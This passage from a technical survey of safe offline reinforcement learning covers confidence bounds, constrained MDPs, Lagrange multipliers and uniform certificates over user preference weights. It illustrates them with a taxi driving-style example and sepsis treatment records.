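The proposition holds for every w, but the loss it allows can exceed the largest loss possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 in size and ε = 0.1, V_max is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the allowed loss is 0.1 × 100/0.01 = 1,000. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound is true of every policy.

The bound is informative only when ε is below 0.02. To limit the loss to 2, or 1 per cent of the range, ε would have to be 0.0002. With 100 states, four actions, two objectives and δ = 0.1, moving a tenth of the probability from one action to another would then take about 19 million records of each action in that state. Scholl and colleagues tested the provably safe algorithms and also found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

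Long horizons cause most of the problem. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears once in V_max and again in the bound, because the proof allows for the largest possible error in every state, always in the same direction. With one decision per trip, as in the taxi example, γ is 0 and the bound is ε, which is 0.04 with the budget above.

### Tests on gridworlds

Satija and colleagues measured how often their algorithms fail on 100 random 10 × 10 gridworlds, where each cell has a 30 per cent chance of being a pit. The agent must cross the grid to reach a goal, and it receives two rewards. The first is 1,000 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The second is −1 for every action taken in a pit. The discount factor is 0.99.

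The experiments varied the weights, the quality of the logging policy and the size of the log, which held 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 episodes. Each method was run 1,200 times at each log size. A run counted as a failure if the new policy did worse than b on either reward. The accepted risk was δ = 0.1.

Maximizing the weighted sum with no constraints failed often at every log size. With only the advantage constraints added, it still failed often on small logs, but less often as the logs grew. The linear program and the importance-sampling method both had failure rates below 10 per cent at every log size. The linear program failed more often with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1. When the researchers tuned ε on one gridworld and used it on all 100, the linear program improved on b by more than the importance-sampling method did with the same data.

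The bound can't explain these low failure rates, because at ε = 0.1 it allows any policy when rewards are as large as the pit penalty, as the calculation above shows. The comparison between methods suggests that staying close to b prevents failures in gridworlds of this kind, but the proof does not extend this finding to a hospital.

In further tests with several kinds of pit, the pattern held for up to 17 objectives. With more than 17, both methods became so conservative that they could usually do no better than return b.

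### Tests on intensive-care records

For the second experiment, the researchers sorted the patients' conditions in the sepsis records described earlier into 750 states. Anyone using the method on such records must estimate b from the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the SPIBB guarantees to this case.

The table gives average scores over ten random splits of the patients. A higher survival score is better, while a lower rare-treatment score means closer agreement with common practice.

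| Weights (survival, common practice) | Method | Survival score | Rare-treatment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| 1, 0 | No constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| 1, 0 | Linear program | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1, 0 | Importance sampling | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| 1, 1 | No constraints | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 1, 1 | Linear program | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 1, 1 | Importance sampling | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| 0, 1 | No constraints | 58.3 | 0.04 |
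| 0, 1 | Linear program | 76.1 | 0.07 |
| 0, 1 | Importance sampling | 76.5 | 0.09 |

With all the weight on survival, the unconstrained policy has by far the best survival score but doubles the rare-treatment score, while both constrained policies stay close to the clinicians. With all the weight on common practice, the unconstrained policy lowers the survival score below the clinicians' level, while the constrained policies raise it above that level. With equal weights, even the unconstrained policy beats the clinicians on both scores, which Satija and colleagues describe as a rare case.

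No patient received any of these new treatments, so the scores are doubly robust off-policy estimates. The highest, 97.7, is hard to believe. The survival reward comes at the end of a stay and shrinks by 1 per cent for every four-hour step. About 86 per cent of the patients survived, which gave the clinicians a score of 64.8. If everyone had survived, with stays of the same length, the score would have been about 90. To reach 97.7, every patient would have to survive and leave within about half a day, when the average stay in the records was 57 hours.

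Poor coverage is a likely cause. The treatments that the survival-only policy recommends make up 3 per cent of the logged choices in the same states, with about five records per state. The clinicians' most common choices make up 51 per cent, with 138 records per state. The estimate for the unconstrained policy therefore depends heavily on its fitted model.

The survival-only policy is also much more aggressive than the doctors. In 722 of the 750 states, the doctors' most common choice was no vasopressors, but the policy recommends them in 562 of these. The linear program with equal weights recommends them in 93.

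### What the user gives up

The table makes the linear program look more responsive to the weights than a single guarantee would allow. Satija and colleagues tuned ε on validation data, and the scores match ε = 0.01 for survival only but ε = 10 or more for the other two settings. At ε = 10 the budget has almost no effect. Holding ε fixed gives a clearer view of what the user controls. Each cell has the survival score followed by the rare-treatment score:

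| ε | Survival only | Equal weights | Common practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 64.9, 13.6 | 64.9, 13.5 | 64.8, 13.5 |
| 0.01 | 66.1, 13.4 | 66.0, 13.2 | 65.4, 13.0 |
| 1 | 84.0, 15.5 | 81.4, 4.6 | 74.2, 0.9 |

At ε = 0.001, a clinician could move the weights from one extreme to the other and get practically the same treatment policy. At ε = 1, changing the weights changes the policy, but the survival-only policy breaks the constraint on rare treatments.

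A survival score is at most 100 in absolute value. With V_max = 100, the bound allows a loss of 10 points at ε = 0.001, 100 points at ε = 0.01 and 10,000 points at ε = 1, so the guarantee is informative only where the user has almost no influence.

These runs also set δ = 1, which formally means no confidence. Because δ is inside a logarithm, using δ = 0.05 instead would make the error terms only about 13 per cent larger, and the bound for the same policies about 13 per cent looser.

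### When the logging policy is itself unsafe

A guarantee relative to b gives no protection if b already breaks the limit. If b harmed 12 per cent of passengers, a policy that also harmed 12 per cent would pass, although the limit is 10 per cent. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of SPIBB, that it assumes b is safe and guarantees no level of safety of its own.

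Satija and colleagues suggest an extension to absolute limits. Written for costs, it relies on a bound of the form

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(b) + (Ĵ_c(π) − Ĵ_c(b)) + ξ

where Ĵ_c is the cost in the estimated model and ξ allows for errors in that model. The log contains b's own costs, so the certifier can bound J_c(b) with Hoeffding's inequality and no importance weights. If the total is within τ, the algorithm returns the policy, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

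This works well in the taxi example. At δ = 0.05, a typical log gives an upper bound of about 0.037 on b's harm rate. Any policy within the budget of 0.04 raises the estimated harm by at most about 0.015, and ξ is 0.04. The three terms add up to about 0.092, so every allowed policy meets the limit of 0.10, whatever the rider's setting. Both bounds have to hold, so the combined risk of error is 0.10.

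At w = 0.7 the car would drive in style B on about 38 per cent of trips and in style C on 1 per cent. That is slower than the rider asked for but much faster than b. If b's harm rate were 12 per cent, the algorithm could return only a policy whose estimated harm was far enough below b's to cover the excess and both margins.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses absolute limits. Users set a threshold for each safety requirement, and a step scores 1 if it violates the requirement. The algorithm checks each new policy by high-confidence off-policy evaluation. The limits don't depend on how b behaves, but every new policy needs its own test.

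Galesloot and colleagues instead add a shield to SPIBB, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the algorithm optimizes anything. The user has to say which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. The method then has four steps:

1. Use the log to compute an interval for every transition probability, so that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.
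2. For each action in each state, find the highest probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. Remove every action for which this probability is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.
4. Remove the same actions from b, and run SPIBB with what is left.

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. The shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones with small logs and about equally well with large ones. In the largest task, a maze with moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size.

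Galesloot and colleagues consider a single reward, but the intervals and the shield do not depend on rewards. One shield should therefore work for every setting of the weights, with the same δ.

However, it guarantees less than a limit on the policy's total risk. Each allowed action has some continuation with a risk below θ, but the policy need not follow it. If the policy takes an action with a 0.9 per cent risk at each of 100 steps, every action can pass at θ = 0.01, while the chance of entering an unsafe state at some point is about 60 per cent. In states where no action passes, the implementation allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies.

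## Constrained decision processes and Lagrange multipliers

Safe policy improvement limits harm indirectly, by keeping a new policy close to b. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) includes the limit as a constraint in the optimization. For given preference weights w, the goal is to maximize J_w(π) over policies with J_c(π) ≤ τ. An engineer who knew every return and cost could handle a change of weights by solving the problem again.

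### A linear program with a limit

Returns and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so a CMDP is a linear program. Let r_w be the weighted sum of the rewards, d₀(s) the probability of starting in state s, and P(s|s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. In the form that Ko and colleagues use, adapted here to costs, the program chooses a non-negative μ to

- maximize Σ μ(s, a) r_w(s, a)
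- subject to Σ_a μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) in every state s
- and Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)τ.

The middle line is the Bellman flow constraint, which ensures that some policy produces μ. That policy takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ over all actions in s. The weights appear only in the first line, so changing them does not change which policies are allowed.

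The cost limit τ cuts off part of the polytope of possible occupancy measures and creates new corners partway along its edges. A policy at a new corner mixes two deterministic policies and has a cost of exactly τ. When the weights favour the part that was cut off, the best allowed policy is usually one of these mixtures.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost:

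L(π, λ) = J_w(π) − λ(J_c(π) − τ)

For a fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary problem with reward r_w − λc. Any policy that meets the limit has L(π, λ) ≥ J_w(π), because the bracket is zero or negative. The maximum of L is therefore at least the best score that the limit allows, whatever the price. The dual problem looks for the price that makes this maximum as small as possible:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ)

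For a linear program with a solution, this minimum equals the best allowed score, a property called strong duality. Proofs usually also assume Slater's condition, that some policy meets the limit with a margin φ > 0. Ko and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier is then at most 1/φ, for scores between 0 and 1. In the taxi example, style A has a harm rate of 0.02 against a limit of 0.10, so φ = 0.08 and the optimal multiplier is at most 12.5, whatever the rider's setting.

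At w = 0.5, styles A, B and C score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.50. B is best and harms 6 per cent of passengers, so the limit has no effect and λ = 0.

At w = 0.9, the scores are 0.27, 0.61 and 0.82. If the company keeps λ = 0, the car drives in style C and the chance of harm rises to 0.15. Moving from B to C adds 0.21 to the score and 0.09 to the chance of harm, so the two styles tie at λ = 0.21/0.09 = 2.33. The best allowed policy uses B on 56 per cent of trips and C on 44 per cent. It has a 0.10 chance of harm and a score of about 0.703, compared with 0.61 for B alone.

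The multiplier also measures how much the best score would fall under a stricter limit. Lowering τ from 0.10 to 0.09 would reduce the score by about 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.023.

### Freezing the price while the weights move

In the taxi example, the correct multiplier is 10w − 6.67 when w is above 2/3. The table compares it with two fixed multipliers, 0, which is correct at w = 0.5, and 2.4, which is just above the correct value at w = 0.9.

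| w | Right λ | Best allowed policy | Policy with λ = 0 (harm) | Policy with λ = 2.4 (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | B | B (0.06) | A (0.02) |
| 0.5 | 0 | B | B (0.06) | B (0.06) |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 56% B, 44% C | C (0.15) | B (0.06) |
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 56% B, 44% C | C (0.15) | B (0.06) |
| 1.0 | 3.33 | 56% B, 44% C | C (0.15) | C (0.15) |

A fixed Lagrange multiplier can be too high or too low. At w = 0.4, the multiplier of 2.4 makes the car slower than the limit requires, and at w = 1 it is too low to keep the car out of style C.

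The best allowed policy is the same at every setting above 2/3, so a certificate for that policy would hold throughout the range. The Lagrange multiplier rises from 0 to 3.33 over that range, so a value computed at one end would be wrong at the other.

A company could set the penalty on harm just above 3.33 and avoid style C at every setting. The car would then stay in style A up to about w = 0.56, instead of switching to B at 0.33. Calculating this penalty also requires C's harm rate, which the log provides the least information about.

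No fixed penalty can replace the limit, even at a single setting. At w = 0.9, a penalty slightly below 2.33 leads to pure C, and one slightly above it leads to pure B. At exactly 2.33, B, C and every mixture of them have the same penalized score, so maximizing the score doesn't determine which mixture meets the limit. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proves that each positive penalty corresponds to some limit, and that each limit that affects the solution corresponds to some penalty. But this result is for one fixed objective, and new weights change which penalty corresponds to which limit.

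### Alternating updates

In practice, engineers usually find the price by trial and correction. They compute the best policy for the current λ, measure its cost, and adjust the price:

λ_(t+1) = max(0, λ_t + η(J_c(π_t) − τ))

where η is a step size. As Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put it in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, the multiplier increases when the policy violates the constraint, which puts a greater penalty on the cost.

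With w = 0.9, η = 10 and a starting multiplier of 0, the best response is C, so the multiplier rises by 0.5 per round until it reaches 2.5. The best response is then B, and the multiplier falls by 0.4. From then on the policy alternates between B and C in a cycle of nine rounds, five with B and four with C. The average over a cycle is the 56/44 mixture, but an engineer who keeps only the last policy gets either B or C, and C breaks the limit.

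The theorems therefore generally concern the average of all rounds. To use such a mixture, the car picks one of the policies at random before each trip and follows it to the end. Le and colleagues suggest that users who want a single policy can pick the one with the best estimates, which in this example would have to be B.

### Estimating the price from a log

So far the harm rates were known. With only a log, the engineer has to estimate the cost of each policy that comes up during the search. Le and colleagues do this as follows:

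1. Learn a policy from the log that maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Estimate the policy's return and cost from the same log.
3. Raise or lower λ according to whether the estimated cost is above the limit.
4. Stop when neither a different policy nor a different price would improve much on the averages so far, and return the mixture of all the policies.

Step 2 uses fitted Q evaluation, which starts with a rough prediction of the total cost that follows each state and action. It then repeatedly fits a regression to the logged cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state, assuming the car follows the new policy from there.

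In one experiment, the agent had to cross a frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes. The log had 5,000 episodes from a policy that mixed random actions into the shortest route. The constraint limited the rate of falling into a hole to 0.1, about three quarters of the logging policy's rate. In tests, the learned mixture stayed within this limit and reached the goal about as well as an agent trained online without a limit.

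The other experiment used a simulated racing car, with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. Early mixtures broke the braking limit, while later ones met both limits and drove about as fast as an unconstrained agent. Le and colleagues then used their multipliers as fixed penalties in a different learning algorithm. The resulting policy drove well but did not keep to the limits acceptably. Because the learning algorithm also changed, this result does not show how much of the failure came from fixing the penalties.

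Their guarantee requires the log to cover the situations that any sequence of policies could reach. This holds if b takes every action in every state with probability above 1/M and no sequence of policies makes any state more than L times as common as it is in the data. The coverage coefficient is then at most LM, which is about 100 for the original taxi log. If b never uses style C, the coefficient is infinite.

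The algorithm can then fail without warning. Suppose the company knows every style's speed and comfort scores but has to estimate harm from a log without style C. The linear model from earlier estimates C's harm rate at 0.09. At w = 0.9, the first policy is C, its estimated cost is within the limit, and λ stays at 0, so the algorithm returns C and reports that the limit is met. At w = 0.5, with the same log, the algorithm starts with B and stays there, so the bad estimate for C doesn't affect the result. Step 3 also compares the limit with an estimate, not an upper bound, so even a good model leaves no margin for sampling error.

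Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to evaluating a policy in every round, because the evaluations are unstable and their errors carry over to later rounds. They choose among a few fixed values of the Lagrange multiplier with a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option to pick more often. Two values were enough for good results, and using more than five added little. The taxi example suggests why two can be enough. At w = 0.9, a multiplier of 0 leads to C and a multiplier of 5 leads to B, so using the two in the right proportions gives the best mixture. But the bandit still relies on the learning algorithm's estimates of how well each policy does, so the log must still support those estimates.

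### Covering only an optimal policy

Later methods need less coverage. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) requires the log to cover only one policy, an optimal one for the constrained problem. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. Pessimistic dual value iteration, which Runzhe Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines a dual method with pessimism, which means assuming values at the worse end of the range the data allow. According to Hong and Tewari, it handles more general constraints, in a setting with fixed-length episodes and a different linear structure.

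Ko and colleagues drop the linear assumption. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids having to estimate the cost of each intermediate policy. Alongside the policy π, it learns a ratio h(s, a) = μ(s, a)/μ_D(s, a), which reweights the records to look as if they came from the occupancy measure μ. It also learns a value function Q and a multiplier λ. With r_λ = r_w − λc, a fixed starting state s₀, and Q(s, π) for the average of Q(s, a) over π's actions, it works with the expression

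(1 − γ)Q(s₀, π) + (1/n) Σ_j h(s_j, a_j)[r_λ(s_j, a_j) + γQ(s′_j, π) − Q(s_j, a_j)] + λ(1 − γ)τ

The algorithm adjusts h and π to raise this number, and adjusts Q and λ to lower it. λ appears in only one term, where it multiplies the difference between (1 − γ)τ and the average of h(s_j, a_j)c(s_j, a_j). It therefore responds to the cost of the reweighted records, which the algorithm can always compute, instead of the cost of a policy that the log may not support. Minimizing over Q also discourages untried actions, because the log has no records of them to keep their Q values from being low.

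COptiDICE, a 2022 method by Jongmin Lee and colleagues, also learns such a ratio under a cost constraint. It then turns the ratio into a policy by imitating the logged actions, using the ratios as weights. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which this step can fail. For a suitable estimate of the ratio, the step returns a policy with value 1/14 instead of 1/2 with probability at least 1/4, regardless of the number of records. PDOCRL does not need this step because the policy is one of its variables.

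### A false solution

PDOCRL searches for a saddle point, a combination where changing h and π cannot raise the expression and changing Q and λ cannot lower it. If the choice of functions is unrestricted, a saddle point gives an optimal policy. But the algorithm searches a restricted family, and Ko and colleagues prove that a saddle point can then fail to give an optimal policy, even if the family contains the right answer.

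In one example, the discount factor is 1/2 and the agent starts at a junction. Going left leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Going right leads to a second junction, where going left gives a reward of 2 per step forever and going right gives no reward. Going left at the first junction is worth 1, as is going right and then left. Going right twice is worth 0.

Suppose the family of occupancy measures contains only the one for going left at once, and the value functions are the optimal one and larger multiples of it. The policy that goes right twice is then part of a saddle point. The optimal value function assigns going right a value of 1, which is calculated as if the agent goes left afterwards. The occupancy measure puts no weight on the second junction, so the saddle-point conditions do not constrain what the policy does there.

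Ko and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the family contains the value function of every policy under consideration, both for the reward alone and with each constraint added. In this example, the family would include the bad policy's true value function, which gives that policy a value of 0. The assumption is strong, and an engineer cannot confirm it from the log. It must also hold for the rewards that new weights create.

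### The guarantee and the benchmark results

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the shortfall in normalized score and the excess over the limit are at most of order

C*(1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) √(log(I|W||Π||Q|/δ) / n)

where C* is a known cap on the optimal policy's concentrability coefficient, I is the number of constraints, and |W|, |Π| and |Q| are the sizes of the families of ratios, policies and value functions.

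This rate omits a constant factor, so it does not give a usable margin for a particular log. In the taxi example with w = 0.9 and 10,000 records, setting the constant and the logarithm to 1 gives an error of about 6, but a harm rate cannot exceed 1.

Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on eight simulated robot tasks and compared it with published results for other methods. The table gives averages over the tasks. A reward of 1 is about the best known for a task, and a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit.

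| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| CDT | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.48 | 3.80 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| PDOCRL | 0.30 | 0.30 |

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which add a Lagrange multiplier to standard offline methods, have costs about three times the limit or more. PDOCRL is the only method whose average cost is within the limit on every task, but it also has the lowest average reward. It does well on two car tasks, with rewards of 0.80 and 0.63 at a cost of 0.11. On the two ant-robot tasks, both reward and cost are close to 0, so the robot is probably safe because it achieves very little. Imitating the safe episodes earns more reward than PDOCRL and also meets the limit on average.

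An average cost below the limit can also hide runs that exceeded it. On two tasks, PDOCRL's average costs were 0.86 and 0.84, with standard deviations of 0.82 and 1.01 across nine runs. Since costs cannot be negative, spreads this wide mean that some runs broke the limit.

The program in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It uses neural networks, caps the ratio h at 10, and returns the last policy instead of the mixture. The results are therefore evidence about a practical method that resembles PDOCRL and do not test the guarantee. A variant that had to extract its policy from the ratio did much worse, with an average reward of −0.22 and a cost of 1.96, which supports making the policy a variable.

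### Coverage for one setting of the weights

The policy that the log must cover depends on w. In the taxi example, the best allowed policy's concentrability coefficient C* is 1.1 for w below 1/3, 11 between 1/3 and 2/3, and 44 above 2/3. PDOCRL's error bound is proportional to C*/√n, so raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of records n needed for the same bound by 16. If the log lacks style C, the guarantee applies at 0.5 but not at 0.9, although the algorithm might still return something safe at 0.9, such as B.

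Chemingui and colleagues argue that changing the reward has little effect on coverage, because concentrability coefficients do not depend on the reward. This is true for a given policy, and for a cap that covers all policies. But a new reward can make a different policy optimal, and that policy has its own coefficient.

Le and colleagues' stronger assumption covers the optimal policy at every w. With PDOCRL, the engineer must supply C* without knowing the optimal policy, and a value that was right at the old weights may be too low at the new ones.

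### When "near-feasible" is not enough

These theorems guarantee near-feasibility, meaning that the cost may exceed the limit by a small error. Guo and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their method. If the limit is 10 per cent and the allowed error is one percentage point, a taxi policy that harms 10.9 per cent of passengers satisfies the guarantee even though it breaks the limit.

Hong and Tewari remove the excess by giving the algorithm a slightly stricter limit than the real one. The log must then also cover a second policy, the best one for a limit stricter by the whole margin φ. In the taxi example with φ = 0.08, that policy is style A, which the log covers very well. In other problems, b may have seldom followed the safest policy. Since the theorem leaves out constants, the engineer still cannot calculate how many records a given tightening needs.

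A held-out test can certify the returned policy at a stated δ, but the optimal policy will rarely pass it when the limit binds. The optimal policy is then exactly at the limit τ, so with δ = 0.05 it passes in at most about 5 per cent of datasets. Even with all 10,000 taxi records available for the test, the expected empirical Bernstein bound reaches 0.10 when style C makes up about 10 per cent of trips and B the rest. At w = 0.9, the rider can therefore expect a certified policy to use style C for at most about 10 per cent of trips, although the true harm rates would allow 44 per cent.

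## One certificate for all preference weights

A held-out test certifies one policy at a time. For a car with a preference control, the certifier could compute a separate bound at every setting, each with δ = 0.05. This protects a rider who picks a setting without regard to the data, but not one who searches through the settings afterwards, because a few of the many bounds will probably be wrong.

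### Weights chosen after the data

Held-out tests have the same problem when an algorithm tries many candidates on the same records. If 100 settings produce 100 different policies, and each policy's bound independently has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 99.4 per cent. A rider who keeps trying settings to find a weak spot can end up with a policy whose bound is too low, and so can a company that is simply looking for the fastest certified setting.

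Separate bounds give, for every w,

Pr(J_c(π_w) ≤ U(π_w)) ≥ 1 − δ

A uniform guarantee puts all the settings inside a single probability:

Pr(J_c(π_w) ≤ U(π_w) for every w) ≥ 1 − δ

Under the uniform guarantee, the rider can choose w in any way, even after studying the log. Some settings may still be unsafe, but the certifier certifies only those with U(π_w) ≤ τ, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of its certificates are correct.

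In *Accommodating Picky Customers*, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) let an adversary choose the weights w before each episode, since nobody can predict the next passenger's taste. In a second setting, the weights arrive only after the learner has finished collecting data. The learner must then, with probability at least 1 − δ, have a near-optimal policy for every w at once. This guarantee covers the score, and a certifier needs one of the same form for the harm.

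### Counting settings or counting policies

The simplest way to get a uniform guarantee is a union bound, which allows each of k bounds to fail with probability at most δ/k. This changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2k/δ) in the empirical Bernstein inequality. Kuzborskij and colleagues prove a lower bound for one policy that fails with probability at most 2e^(−x), so comparing N policies likewise adds only ln N to x.

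A control that moves in steps of 0.001 has 1,000 settings, but these produce only three driving styles. The table shows the expected upper bounds for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Style | Alone | Corrected for 3 policies | Corrected for 1,000 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.092 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

B passes in about 59 per cent of datasets, instead of 81, when the certifier counts policies, but in only about 1 per cent when the certifier counts settings, even though the cars behave identically in both cases. Even when counting policies, the margin is small, because B's expected bound would exceed 0.10 with five policies on the list.

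A grid of weights can also miss a policy. Suppose the company adds a fourth style with a speed score of 0.75 and a comfort score of 0.4002. This style is best only for w between about 0.6665 and 0.6668, a range that contains no multiple of 0.001. If the control moves continuously, a rider can still select the style, but none of the bounds computed on the grid applies to it.

A union bound over settings also assumes that the engineer did not learn any π_w from the test records. Bounds for all three styles do not need this assumption, because any deterministic policy the engineer learns is one of the three. In larger problems, the engineer can use D₁ to find the policies the control can produce and then test them on D₂.

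Upper bounds for the three styles are enough to bound any of the infinitely many mixtures of them. A mixture's chance of harm is the weighted average of its styles' chances of harm, so the same weighted average of their bounds is an upper bound for the mixture. This helps with the entropy bonus described earlier, which makes the proportions of the three styles change whenever the control moves. With a bonus of strength 0.1 and a typical log, the averaged bound stays within the limit for every w up to about 0.44, while the true chance of harm stays within it up to about 0.67.

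### A logarithm against a multiple

The number of records B needs is proportional to ln(2k/δ). For its expected bound to meet the limit, B needs about 7,000 records on its own, 20,000 when corrected for 1,000 policies, and 33,000 when corrected for a million. The number also grows slowly as objectives are added. Five weights in steps of 0.01 can be set in about 4.6 million ways, and correcting for all of them multiplies the number of records needed by about five.

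Poor coverage raises the number of records needed far more than a longer list of policies does. A style as safe as B but as rare in the log as C would need about 63,000 records on its own, nine times as many as B. The list would have to grow to several trillion policies to raise B's requirement that much. With 10,000 records, the rare style would have an expected bound of 0.21 and would fail however carefully the certifier counted policies. C's bound of 0.34 is also far above the limit before any correction.

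The remedy for C is to collect more records of it. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, design logging policies for data whose later use is unknown. They judge a logging policy by its largest value of 1/b(a), which determines the widest confidence interval over all actions. Their method multiplies every logging probability by a safety factor α and gives the freed probability to the rarest actions. For non-negative rewards, this keeps the expected reward at or above α times its old value.

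With α = 0.95, the taxi company would raise style C from 1 per cent of trips to about 6, so a policy that always uses C would need about a sixth as many records. But collecting those records would expose more passengers to a dangerous style and raise the overall harm rate from 2.5 to 3.1 per cent. Adding uniform randomness, the more common practice, would raise C to only 3.6 per cent of trips under the same rule.

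### Policies that change smoothly and policies that jump

Covering arguments extend the union bound to sets of policies too large to list. The certifier picks a finite set of policies such that every policy the user can reach is close to one of them. The certifier then applies the union bound to this finite set and adds a margin for the distance between a reachable policy and the nearest one in the set.

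This works for softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a score, called a logit. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a short proof that the action probabilities change smoothly with the logits. If the logits move at a constant rate over one unit of time, and g(a) is the total change in the logit of action a, then the probability of a changes at the rate π(a)(g(a) − ḡ), where ḡ is the average of g under the current policy. The absolute values of these rates always sum to at most twice the largest |g(a)|, so the absolute changes in probability do too.

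In the taxi example with a bonus of strength 0.1, moving w by 0.0005 changes each logit by at most 0.004. The probabilities then change by at most 0.008 in total, and the chance of harm by at most 0.004. So checking 1,000 settings with an extra margin of 0.004 is enough to cover every setting of the control.

Hong and Tewari use a general version of this argument. For softmax policies with d parameters and a parameter vector of length at most G, the logarithm of the number of policies needed to come within ε of every such policy is at most d ln(1 + 16G/ε). With d = 10, G = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 97, compared with 3.7 for ln(2/δ). *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) also uses softmax policies and covers every Lagrange multiplier up to a fixed cap. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026) likewise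 has to prove that its policies change smoothly with their parameters before covering them.

A bonus of strength 0.001 would need a grid 100 times finer, and the required number of settings grows without limit as the bonus shrinks to zero. Without the bonus, the argument fails because the car drives in pure A on one side of w = 1/3 and pure B on the other, and these policies are as far apart as two policies can be, however close the two settings are. In the taxi example, the certifier can count styles instead. With infinitely many states, there may be no finite list of styles, and even a tiny change in the weights may switch the action in some state.

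This difficulty affected the analysis in the conference version of *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used the class of all greedy policies, those that always take the action with the highest estimated value. A later version corrected the analysis by switching to softmax policies and a different distance measure.

Wu and colleagues cover the weights themselves and need no softmax, because their guarantee is about the score. A small change in the weights changes the best achievable score only slightly, even where the best policy jumps. The chance of harm can jump with the policy, so a fine grid can show that every setting has a nearly optimal policy and still miss a jump in the chance of harm from 0.06 to 0.15.

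### Every policy at once

The most general approach bounds the error for every policy, including those that no weights lead to. In *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) estimate a model of the environment from the log and ask how many episodes are needed for the model's estimate of the return to be within ε of the truth for every policy. Replacing the reward with the cost gives a certificate that holds for any w.

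The result for deterministic policies also uses a union bound. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are A^(HS) such policies, and the logarithm of that number is HS ln A, which can be large. The sepsis records have 750 states and 25 dose combinations, so there are 25^750 ways to assign one dose combination to each state. The logarithm of this number is about 2,400, and a plain union bound would require about 650 times as many records. Correcting for many weights therefore requires few extra records only if the weights lead to a manageable number of policies.

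*Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) proves that methods based on an estimated model cannot avoid a factor of S, the number of states, when the guarantee covers every policy. Consider an action that leads to one of S states, where the policy makes one more decision. The model's estimates of the S probabilities are all slightly wrong. For a policy fixed in advance, these errors partly cancel. But some policy earns its rewards mainly in the states whose probabilities the model overestimates, and for that policy the errors add up.

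They also study users who change the reward function after the data have been collected. The table leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors. Yin and colleagues allow the environment's transition probabilities to differ from step to step, while Yin and Wang keep them fixed.

| What has to hold at once | Episodes needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate return for one policy | H²/(d_m ε²) | Yin and colleagues |
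| Accurate returns for all deterministic policies | H³S/(d_m ε²) | Yin and colleagues |
| Near-optimal policies for K reward functions | H² log K/(d_m ε²) | Yin and Wang |
| Near-optimal policies for all reward functions | H²S/(d_m ε²) | Yin and Wang |

The results for many reward functions apply to scores, so they do not limit harm. Wu and colleagues show that preference weights are easier to handle than arbitrary reward functions. When the learner collects its own data, the factor of S, the number of states, becomes the smaller of S and the number of objectives. With three objectives and 750 states, the factor is 3 instead of 750.

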